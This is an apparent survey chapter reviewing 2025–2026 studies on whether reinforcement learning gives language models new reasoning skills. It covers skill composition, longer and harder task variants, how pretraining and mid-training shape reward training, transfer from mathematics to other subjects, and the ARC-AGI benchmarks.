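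Reinforcement learning provably makes a model more likely to take a step when ρ, the chance of a right answer with the step divided by the chance without it, is above 1, and less likely when ρ is below 1. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and a model that skips the first step and guesses is right 50% of the time. If the correct first step leads to the right answer 80% of the time, ρ is 1.6 and the model learns to take it. But a model that is poor at the later steps might be right only 45% of the time after the correct first step. Then ρ is 0.9, and training makes the model less likely to take that step. A weak base model can therefore settle on a wrong combination of skills even though it has every skill it needs.

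If the correct skill has a clear advantage at each step, the number of training updates needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. In the proof, the model retries each question until it succeeds, and only the successful attempts count towards an update. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, most of the computation goes into failed attempts, which the number of updates doesn't include.

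Real models sometimes fail to learn even from correct attempts. Chen, He and Zhao followed training problems that three models initially solved less than 10% of the time. On between 17% and 30% of these problems, the models made some correct attempts during training but never reached a 10% success rate. Supplying more correct attempts didn't help. These problems required parameter changes that had little in common with those for other problems, so progress on other problems didn't carry over to them.

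### What "new" can mean

A skill can be new because the model performs it far more reliably than before, combines known steps in a new way, or uses a step it didn't previously have. The evidence is strongest that reinforcement learning improves reliability.

Greater reliability on single steps can look like a new ability. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step chain 0.24% of the time (0.3^5), while at 70% per step it succeeds 17% of the time. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on single operations in four unusual algebraic systems, such as adding distances written in a letter code, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains that the base models never solved in 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight.

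Wang, Li and colleagues call this a new capability, but whether it counts as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If the base model solves a problem on 0.24% of attempts, it has a 73% chance of never solving it in 128 attempts, but a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. For someone who needs a correct answer at the first attempt, the improvement is large whether or not the capability is new. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations that they had previously mastered. Losses of this kind would also produce the crossing in Yue and colleagues' curves.

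Improving a model's individual steps doesn't always improve its ability to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on data-structure operations, such as inserting or deleting an item in a list. Reward training on single operations brought little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. It also left accuracy close to zero on larger tasks that required merging the results of separate branches, although the model performed the individual operations almost perfectly. Training on whole sequences improved accuracy on both the sequences and the single operations. Better steps may have been enough in Wang, Li and colleagues' experiment because the steps were often unreliable at first and each chain repeated one kind of operation.

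Training on combinations also works outside artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on the separate problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that reward training on Countdown carried over to more numbers and to unpractised arrangements of operations, though some arrangements remained difficult. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach new combinations, as long as the model sometimes succeeds at a simpler version.

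There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning can supply a missing step. When He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that needed an additional skill, such as handling data in several dimensions or working out the task from a story about clinic appointments, accuracy rose only modestly. In Qu's experiment, models that had learned only one of the two operations scored zero both before and after RLVR. RLVR raised their success rate to between 17% and 40% only after they had seen the other operation used in 300 mixed examples, so the missing step came from the examples.

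DELTA's HAS puzzles are the best candidate for an exception. However, nobody measured whether Qwen3-4B already had the separate skills the puzzles require, so it could have succeeded by combining familiar programming ideas in a new way. For models of the sizes tested (up to 32 billion parameters), a developer who knows that a basic skill is missing should teach it through examples before using rewards.

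## Longer and harder versions of trained tasks

A harder version of a trained task often requires only more of the same steps. Some loss of accuracy is then unavoidable, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Models often lose much more accuracy than that. In DataAlchemy, for example, one extra letter was enough to make them fail. This may be because the model stops using the method that worked on the easier problems.

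### Abandoning a method that works

Pang and Wang gave a model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, together with an output, and asked for several different inputs that would produce it. In one problem, each output digit is the absolute difference between an input digit and the next one, with the last digit compared to the first. The output is 22, and the model must find three inputs. If the input is ab, both output digits equal |a − b|, so the model only has to find pairs of digits that differ by 2. It answers 20, 31 and 42.

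Pang and Wang call this method derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess a complete input, run the function on it and try again if the result is wrong. Enumeration works well enough for two digits, since 16 of the 100 possible inputs give 22, but it soon becomes impractical for longer inputs. With this function, once the solver has picked the first digit, each later digit has at most two possible values. A ten-digit output therefore leaves at most 5,120 of the ten billion possible inputs to consider.

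Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on 18 functions with outputs of four to six digits. Several inputs could produce the same output, and each problem required two answers. On six unseen functions of the same kind, the model scored just over 90%. Harder tests required three to six answers, used outputs of six to ten digits, or did both. The largest shift, called Length Change, used functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input.

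Accuracy stayed above 80% when the model only had to give more answers, but was 6% on the Length Change test. Another language model classified the method behind each answer and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100 samples. The share of answers classified as derivation fell from 85% on familiar problems to less than half on every harder test except the one that only asked for more answers. In most failures, the model kept guessing in a loop until it ran out of tokens.

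The model seems to settle on a method very early. Pang and Wang trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the start of the chain of thought, before the model had written anything about the function. The classifier predicted the method significantly better than was possible from the function and the test alone.

Length Change differs from the training task in more than length. Its functions reduce digits modulo 5, whereas the training functions that wrap around do so modulo 10. One of its questions also has a nine-digit output and asks for three answers. The score of 6% therefore can't be attributed to length alone, but the loss of derivation also occurred on the tests that kept the original functions.

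### Why one-answer problems helped

The remedy was to give half of the training problems a single correct input. A typical function in these problems reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit. These problems are less like the harder tests, which all ask for several answers, and they aren't clearly more difficult. The table shows the results on Length Change, in per cent.

| Training problems | Accuracy, main run | Accuracy, mean of three runs | Derivation, main run | Derivation, mean of three runs |
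|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers only | 6.0 | 5.3 | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| Half with one answer | 25.2 | 21.7 | 91.6 | 93.3 |

Pang and Wang explain this by how often guesses succeed. If a six-digit problem has one valid input, a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. With 64 valid inputs, the chance is 64 times as high, so enumeration is rewarded more often.

Their theory tracks p_t, the model's chance of eventually answering correctly once it has written t tokens. The final reward R is 1 or 0, and for an attempt of T tokens

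$$R - p_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

because the intermediate terms cancel and the chance at the end is simply R. They prove that GRPO, averaged over many attempts in large groups, credits each token according to the change it makes in p, even though the algorithm sees only the final reward. A derivation step that rules out most inputs raises p a lot, while a failed guess hardly changes it. One-answer problems should widen this difference. That last step is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover it.

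The experiments support the explanation fairly well. Adding the same number of extra functions with several answers didn't help, so greater variety isn't the cause. Derivation also increased with two other changes that make guessing less rewarding: lowering the token limit from 8,000 to 5,000 and adding extra restrictions on the digits.

But the change of method can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. In the main run, the first model used derivation in 48% of its Length Change answers and scored 6% overall, so at most 12.5% of its derivations were correct. At that rate, using derivation in 92% of answers would give a score of about 11%, but the actual score was 25%. Unless the first model used derivation mainly on the hardest problems, the mixed training must also have made the derivations more accurate.

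And 25% is still low for a model that nearly always chooses the right method. When Pang and Wang raised the share of one-answer problems to three quarters, derivation became even more common but accuracy fell. In a sample of problems on which the models disagreed, execution errors such as wrong modular arithmetic rose from 24% to 33%, and the model sometimes gave too few answers. The model trained on the even mixture also did slightly better on ordinary mathematics. It averaged 39.8% on six tests, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model and 35.9% for the model trained only on problems with several answers, though three of those tests have just 30 or 40 questions.

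### Longer routes

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a failure on longer problems comes from errors in the parts. The researchers trained small eight-layer models from scratch on grid maps. The models first read random walks over all the maps, including the test maps, and so learned which places are connected. They then practised shortest routes of up to 20 steps on a single map with 2,000 places. Given a start and a destination, the model writes the route as compass directions, without reasoning first.

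The model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time on maps where it had never practised finding them. It did much worse on routes longer than those in training. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts, each of a length seen in training, and tested the model on the parts separately. The table gives the success rates.

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
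| Whole route correct | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| Both parts correct when tested separately | 84.6 | 79.6 |
| Whole route correct, when both parts are | 81.1 | 58.9 |

Success on the whole route falls by 24 points from the first group to the second. About 4 of those points are because the model solves the parts less reliably. About 18 come from routes whose parts the model could solve separately but not in one go.

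Tong and colleagues call this failure recursive instability, but the term doesn't explain it. The cause may be the model's estimate of the remaining distance. On an unseen map, a small classifier could read this distance from the model's internal activity to within a band of two steps 86% of the time. Training on shortest routes never involved a distance above 20, so a 35-step route begins at a distance the model has never had to use. The model probably doesn't lose track of its position, since even before it learned shortest routes it could write far longer walks without an illegal move.

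The effect of extra training examples is consistent with this. Adding routes of 32 or 34 steps, which made up about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little even when they made up 12% of the data, and adding 80-step routes made performance worse.

Reward training (RLVR) didn't solve the problem. SFT improved at first and then got worse with repeated passes over the data, while RLVR remained stable but never beat the best SFT model. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised the scores of both, but scores still fell with length. A program could supply perfect solutions to imitate, which gave SFT an advantage it lacks in most reasoning tasks.

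The choice of training questions mattered more for new maps. With the same small number of examples, training on many different pairs of places with one route each gave 94% success, compared with 82% for fewer pairs with 32 routes each. Hou and colleagues benefited from extra solutions in mathematics, but they added these to a fixed set of problems without removing any.

### Harder instances, combined skills and new methods

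OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark by Sun and colleagues, separately tests harder instances of a problem type seen in training, problems that combine two trained skills, and problems on which the trained method no longer works. For each setting, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems. The harder instances came from difficulty levels above the two used in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points.

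| Shift | Example | Familiar problems | Shifted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder instances | Zebra Logic (puzzles solved by elimination) | 30 → 91 | 83 after training |
| Harder instances | Geometry | +31 points | +8 points |
| Harder instances | Greatest common divisor, level 5 | | 3 → 3 |
| Combined skills | Rotating polygons and matching letter patterns | 13 → 69 and 6 → 16 | Typically under +6 points across all pairs |
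| New method | Rank of a matrix | +56 points | 70 → 40 |

Harder instances gave by far the best results, but the results varied a lot between topics. Training on levels 1 to 4 instead of 1 and 2 made no difference to performance on greatest common divisor problems at level 5. So training close to the target difficulty isn't always enough, although it worked for routes.

The results for combined skills partly reflect weakness in the individual skills. If a model succeeds at rotation 69% of the time and at pattern matching 16% of the time, and the two are independent, it would use both correctly only about 11% of the time even if it combined them perfectly. In further tests, Sun and colleagues found gains of 7.5 to 15 points for some closely related pairs of skills, but these gains shrank or disappeared when they replaced one of the skills.

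Problems that need a new method are harder in a different way. In one setting, the training problems are cubic equations that the model can solve by testing a list of possible fractions. One test problem is

$$x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x - 4 = 0$$

The only candidates on the list, ±1, ±2 and ±4, all fail. The equation can be solved by substituting x = t − 2/t, which nothing in the practice problems suggests. This turns the first three terms into t⁵ − 32/t⁵. With u = t⁵, the equation becomes u² − 4u − 32 = 0, so u is 8 or −4, and both give x ≈ 0.196.

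After training, the model often scored 0% on such problems. The one clear improvement, of 10 points, came from simple cases on which the old method still worked. On matrix rank, the untrained model already did well on the test problems, and practice with the usual method lowered its score by 30 points. This resembles the card and Sokoban experiments, in which SFT made models keep to an old rule, except that here reward training caused the drop.

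Training a single 7-billion-parameter model on a thousand problems gives a low estimate of what reward training can achieve. The two-stage training in DELTA went much further on puzzles that had looked just as hopeless. Sun and colleagues also tested four leading reasoning models from early 2025, whose accuracy fell from near the maximum to near zero as the problems got harder, but those models are too old to show where the limit is now.

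### Training just beyond the familiar range

Many of these differences may come from how far the training problems lie beyond what the model can already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch, so that they controlled all the training data. The data consisted of computer-generated word problems, for example about the numbers of lions and elephants in several zoos. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

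Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train separate copies of the model, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of operation counts.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 in that range by up to 42 points. It also helped with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on 17 to 20 operations helped very little, because the model earned almost no rewards to learn from.

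This fits both sides of the dispute over new skills, since Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems within the base models' reach and Yuan and colleagues tested harder ones. However, the improvement on the hardest problems is modest with a single attempt. After training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, a model solved 23% of problems with 15 to 20 operations when it had 128 attempts, but under 6% when it had one.

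Success also depended on how much of the pretraining text consisted of problems from the upper end of its difficulty range. When these problems made up 0.1% of the text, later reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 6 points, compared with 22 points when they made up 20%.

### How much pretraining a new setting needs

Word problems can also have different stories but the same arithmetic. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems of every length and a small share of school problems, all with two operations. Reward training then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations.

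Reward training failed to carry the skill over to school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The short school problems in the pretraining text were enough for the model to connect the school setting with the arithmetic it had learned from zoo problems.

The 1% threshold depends on the setup. Here it amounts to about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of school problems. When Zhang and colleagues included school problems of every length in pretraining, 0.1% was enough, and the skill carried over even if reward training used only zoo problems. The total failure at 0% is also partly unavoidable, because a model trained from scratch has had no exposure to the words of the new story. The web text used to pretrain large models covers schools, hospitals and most other settings,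 though not necessarily in problems that require calculation.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reward training. The model still learns by predicting text, but the text is closer to the tasks it will practise later. Zhang and colleagues used mostly worked problems with 11 to 14 operations and kept total computation fixed. By their estimate, reward training on one problem, with six attempts, takes as much computation as training on 20,480 tokens of text.

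Mid-training followed by RLVR beat RLVR alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using 20% of the compute for RLVR gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using 80% was best for 15 to 20. Mid-training seems to make the model reliable at the difficulty its worked examples cover, and RLVR seems to extend this to harder problems. But mid-training didn't always help, since RLVR alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems with the larger compute budgets.

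### Evidence from larger models

The training experiments above used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and their main tasks were artificial, except for OMEGA's mathematics. Pang and Wang also tried two other models but excluded them from the main analysis. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on familiar problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 training steps, which left little to study. It is therefore unknown whether a stronger model would also abandon derivation on harder problems.

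Tong and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to repeat only their finding about training questions. They fine-tuned the model on small sets of mathematics problems with written solutions. In one category, choosing problems that covered many different sets of operations raised accuracy from 70% to 82%, while using fewer problems with ten solutions each raised it to 72%. They didn't test longer problems on this model.

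The closest counterpart to Tong and colleagues' route experiment is *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which applies reward training to models that read images of mazes. In artificial mazes, the models abruptly stopped succeeding beyond a certain path length. On real maps the limit was less abrupt, and all the models sometimes solved routes of more than ten steps. Reward training helped at nearly every model size and on nearly every type of map, with the largest gains for models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. SFT helped only a little on longer routes, the reverse of what Tong and colleagues found, so which method works better depends on the set-up.

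The *Reproduction logbook* from a 2026 reproducibility challenge checked six claims from the study by Zhang and colleagues and confirmed five. It did not confirm the claim that rewarding correct intermediate steps both reduces shortcuts and improves reasoning. In the released results for the hardest problems, shortcuts became rarer, but pass@128 fell from 42.8% to 3.1% or less. The logbook used the study's released data and models, so it doesn't show whether the results hold at a larger scale.

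There is more large-scale work on the intermediate stage, mid-training. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which Llama models, which usually gain less from reinforcement learning than Qwen models, caught up with stronger Qwen models after mid-training on structured reasoning. *PRISM*, by Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, studies how mid-training interacts with reinforcement learning in three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These experiments are relevant to whether mid-training is useful, but they don't test the 1% figure or the rule about training just beyond the familiar range.

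That rule also has some theoretical support. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* finds, in a mathematical model of the training stages, that reinforcement learning keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks aren't too difficult. Developers of large models can't easily tell which difficulties pretraining covered, but they can estimate the useful range by sampling. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model fails at the first attempt but solves within many, and updating the selection as the model improves.

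## From mathematics to other subjects

Longer routes and harder equations still test a model on the subject it practised. Developers often hope that training on mathematics will also improve a model's reasoning about chemistry, contracts or a patient's symptoms. Two studies from 2025 tested this on many models. One emphasises that reward training on mathematics improves performance in other subjects, and the other that the gains are mostly limited to tasks similar to the training data.

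### An index of transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on three groups of four benchmarks each. The mathematics group consists of competition problems. The "other reasoning" group covers graduate science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and exams for health specialists (HeadQA). The "non-reasoning" group covers answering questions about a passage (CoQA), applying common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and spotting invented facts (HaluEval).

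For a group g of n benchmarks, they average the relative gains over the base model, and then divide by the same average for mathematics:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} \frac{\text{trained}_b - \text{base}_b}{\text{base}_b}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

A transfer index (TI) of 50 means that the relative gain on the other tasks was half that on mathematics. A negative index means that performance on the other tasks fell.

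Of the 15 models for which the paper lists indices, 14 improved on other reasoning tasks. On non-reasoning tasks, five of the six RLVR models improved and all nine SFT models got worse. But all six RLVR models started as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started as versions already trained to follow instructions, which had less room to improve on non-reasoning tests and more existing ability to lose.

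Huan and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with RLVR and twice with SFT on correct solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B. One SFT run used solutions with long exploratory reasoning, and the other used more direct solutions. The table gives average scores in per cent and the published indices.

| | Base model | RLVR | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, direct solutions |
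|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| Index, other reasoning | | 79.6 | 68.6 | 741.5 |
| Index, non-reasoning | | 29.3 | −41.2 | −250.2 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for RLVR on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The index is a poor guide to these results. SFT on direct solutions gets 741.5 mainly because the model learned so little mathematics that the denominator is tiny. A low base score also inflates the numerator. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, a multiple-choice test, while every trained copy scored between 65% and 70%, which suggests that the grading program often couldn't read the base model's answers. ACPBench accounts for 87% of RLVR's relative gain on other reasoning. Excluding it lowers RLVR's index to about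 15 and the index for SFT on long reasoning to about zero. When ACPBench is included, the published scores give SFT on long reasoning a slightly higher index than RLVR (86 against 84), although the paper reports a lower one.

RLVR still does better, but the transfer is much smaller than the figure of 79.6 suggests. The clearest gains are on LiveCodeBench, from 29.7% to 40.6%, and GPQA, from 42.6% to 57.7%. The HeadQA score rose by only 2.6 points.

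Format may also explain part of the damage from SFT. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual content from invented content, so guessing should score about 50%, yet the SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%. On MC-TACO, SFT on direct solutions barely changed the score (from 67.7% to 66.1%), while SFT on long reasoning cut it to 38.2%.

### Drift in internal states and word choice

Huan and colleagues also measured how far training shifted each model's internal activations from those of its base model. They reduced the activations at every layer to their two main directions of variation, averaged the positions across layers, and measured the distance between the averages before and after training. On mathematics, the distance was 8.5 for RLVR and 19.2 for SFT on long reasoning. On non-reasoning tasks, the distances were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, although RLVR raised scores on those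 tasks by 7.5 points and SFT lowered them by more than 24. The size of this shift therefore can't by itself explain why SFT lowered the scores.

The methods differ more clearly in word choice. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence, which compares two models' next-token probabilities and is zero when they are identical, was 0.019 for RLVR and 0.283 for SFT on direct solutions. Another measure is based on where each token the trained model writes ranks in the base model's list of likely tokens. The average shift in rank was about 1 place for RLVR and 10.6 for the same SFT model.

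One prompt, for example, was for a resignation email, with an instruction to repeat the request before writing anything else. The RLVR model did so. The model trained on long reasoning began by discussing what the user wanted, then produced thousands of repetitive tokens. It had carried over habits from mathematics solutions, such as writing "wait" and "alternatively", to a task that didn't need them.

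The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* now attributes the difference to training on the model's own attempts, whether the signal comes from reward or supervised learning, rather than to reward itself, as an earlier version did. This is consistent with the experiments on matched rollouts. The SFT runs made one and a half passes over the data, which may also have been too short to recover from the early dip in performance on other subjects that *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reported.

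### Training on mathematics, code or knowledge

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 reward-trained models with the models they were built from, on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects. Twelve of the 18 got worse outside their training subjects, and eight got worse within them.

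Some of the largest losses again look like format failures. One model trained on mathematics and code improved from 77% to 89% on GSM8K but fell from 64% to 7% on TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a table supports a statement and guessing would score about 50%. Such cases don't account for the whole result, because the median change outside the training subjects was a loss of 2.5 points.

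Hu and colleagues call mathematics and code structured because solutions follow definite logical steps. They call law, finance and medicine unstructured because these subjects require background knowledge and interpretation. Models trained on structured subjects gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-heavy tests. Hu and colleagues report that models trained on unstructured material gained 21.4 points on mathematics and 12.2 on code. They suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning.

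That second half of the asymmetry is weak. One of the models they class by its instruction-following training, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, scored 56% on AIME 2024, compared with 3% for Meta's original Llama model. The gain includes the effect of everything Nvidia did in between. Both models trained on finance got worse on GSM8K and AMC.

A second experiment, by Hu and colleagues, isolates the effect of the training subject. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The knowledge problems covered many subjects but excluded mathematics, code and simple fact recall. The table gives accuracy in per cent on eight of the tests.

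| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
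| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

Training on mathematics improved results on code, but the reverse effect was small. Training on knowledge produced gains of about one point on the two mathematics tests shown, far below the 21 points in the survey. Overall, none of the three copies improved significantly outside its own domain.

Results varied across the knowledge-heavy fields, however. Law scores hardly changed under any of the three kinds of training, PubMedQA scores rose slightly under all of them, and most of the overall loss came from finance. The copy trained on knowledge did worst of all on finance, even though its rewards on its own training questions rose by 71%. Hu and colleagues count this as poor transfer within a domain, but it is equally reasonable to say that finance was a new subject for that model and that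 "knowledge" is too broad a label to be useful for prediction.

### Why the conclusions differ

The starting models explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Huan and colleagues started with a base model that had a lot to learn about answering questions of any kind. Hu and colleagues started with a small model that had already learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so its starting score already included any general benefit of writing out steps. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics instead, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere. They present this as the same pattern because the gap between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere was about 5 points for both models. However, Llama improved on other subjects, while the first model lost 1.8 points on them.

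The two studies also calculate their averages differently. Huan and colleagues use relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts six times as much as one from 60% to 70%. Hu and colleagues use percentage points and weight each benchmark by its number of questions, so a few large tests can dominate the average.

The two studies also differ in what they count as another subject. Half of Huan and colleagues' other reasoning tests cover science and programming, which are close to mathematics in method, and none cover law or finance. The studies mostly agree on comparable tests. Mathematics training improved LiveCodeBench scores in both, and changed the medical and legal scores by less than three points in either direction.

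### Training on several subjects

If transfer is limited, a developer can train on more subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They first trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

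Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on them directly. Training on other domains raised scores far more on easy tests such as MATH-500 than on the harder AIME. Training on all six domains together matched or beat training on the target domain alone.

Training on harder mathematics problems could reduce performance in other subjects. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on difficult mathematics scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after training on a mixture of difficulties. But it scored 73.1% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 82.3% after training on the mixture.

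Cheng and colleagues then trained on the whole collection and tested on 17 benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3%, against 35.4% for the best comparable open model, and the larger model averaged 54.2%, against 47.5% for its best rival. Much of this lead comes from domains that GURU covers but the rivals' training didn't. On logic-grid puzzles, for instance, the smaller model scored 39% and its rivals scored 1% or less. On the two benchmarks outside all six domains, a rival trained on a broad range of web questions beat the smaller GURU model. The larger GURU model beat its rivals on both, but by only 0.2 points on one.

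Mixing subjects also worked less well for Hu and colleagues. They trained their already distilled model on 40,000 problems, split equally among mathematics, code and knowledge. Its score rose by 1.9 points on code but fell by 2.2 on knowledge and 3.6 on mathematics.

### Practising inference without facts

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tried to teach models basic forms of inference instead of subjects. In the deduction problems, the model finds truth values that satisfy a logical formula. In the induction problems, it finds the next number in a sequence, and in the abduction problems, it works back from a goal to the conditions that would make it true. These training problems involve no knowledge of the world, but the test problems do, and include detective stories, everyday explanations and claims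 from Wikipedia and Twitter. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, which reduces the format problem.

Deduction transferred best. With supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger Llama model, the best average rose from 55.4% to 58.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 68.4% to 70.1% for Qwen3-8B. The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 14.6 points, but that is not a gain in these averages.

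Even the smaller gains come from the best of many attempts. Cao and colleagues combined four kinds of training data (the three forms and a mixture) with four ways of updating the model. Averaged over all 16, Llama scored 55.2% and Qwen 65.0%, each lower than before this training. Only 4 of the 16 Qwen variants improved, and all four used upcycling, a method that adds new networks beside some of the existing ones and trains only the additions. The best score with the mixture was lower than the best score with each single form. The best Llama variant gained 10 points on WinoWhy, a test of explanations for everyday statements, and lost 5 on the detective stories.

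### Shared steps, prior knowledge or longer answers

Hu and colleagues attribute transfer to shared patterns of reasoning. They had one model solve 1,470 test problems and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then compared how often each kind of step occurs in different subjects, using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-heavy tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy tasks. The low value for mathematics and code fits the transfer from mathematics to code. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why mathematics helped code more than code helped mathematics. It also implies that training on mathematics should help with finance more than training on code does, yet the copy trained on mathematics lost more there.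 The labels may be too coarse to capture the relevant differences, since "calculating" covers both a long division and a step in a legal argument.

Cao and colleagues' deduction results are better evidence that reasoning steps can transfer, because their training problems contained no facts to learn. The results also suggest that the effect is small and that the damage from SFT can easily outweigh it.

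Cheng and colleagues favour the explanation that mathematics, code and science improve so readily because pretraining covered them heavily, and reward training in any domain draws that ability out. Cheng describes this as an assumption in *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, one of the universities behind the study. The team didn't measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained. The controlled experiments with zoo and school problems are consistent with the explanation, since a skill transferred to a new setting only when pretraining had included enough of that setting. If the explanation is right, reward training should also bring little improvement where a model lacks the facts, as on MedQA, where scores stayed close to those expected from guessing among four options.

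Longer answers alone don't explain the transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained on one domain at a time, answers grew longer in mathematics and science but shorter in code, logic and tables, while rewards rose in all five. Huan and colleagues' SFT model had learned to write long answers, but it did worst on the non-reasoning tasks. Length could still explain part of the transfer from mathematics to science, where longer working is useful. We can't tell how much from the studies by Huan and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, because neither gave the untrained model the same number of tokens per question as the trained one.

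## Frontier models on tasks designed to be new

The ARC-AGI tests use invented tasks that should resemble nothing in a model's training data and that require no knowledge of any subject. They go further than testing a mathematics-trained model on law or medicine, because its pretraining text is full of both. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first test in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. On the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, the best score by a frontier model (one of the most capable models from the leading developers) rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

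### Puzzles and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair shows a closed outline with one coloured dot inside, and the second shows the outline filled with the dot's colour. The new grid contains two outlines with dots of different colours, so the solver must fill each outline with the colour of its dot.

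*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third test, gives reasons why practice shouldn't help much with such puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a memorised answer is useless, and a handful of examples is too few for statistical pattern-matching. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. The Foundation also keeps the puzzles for official scoring private. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

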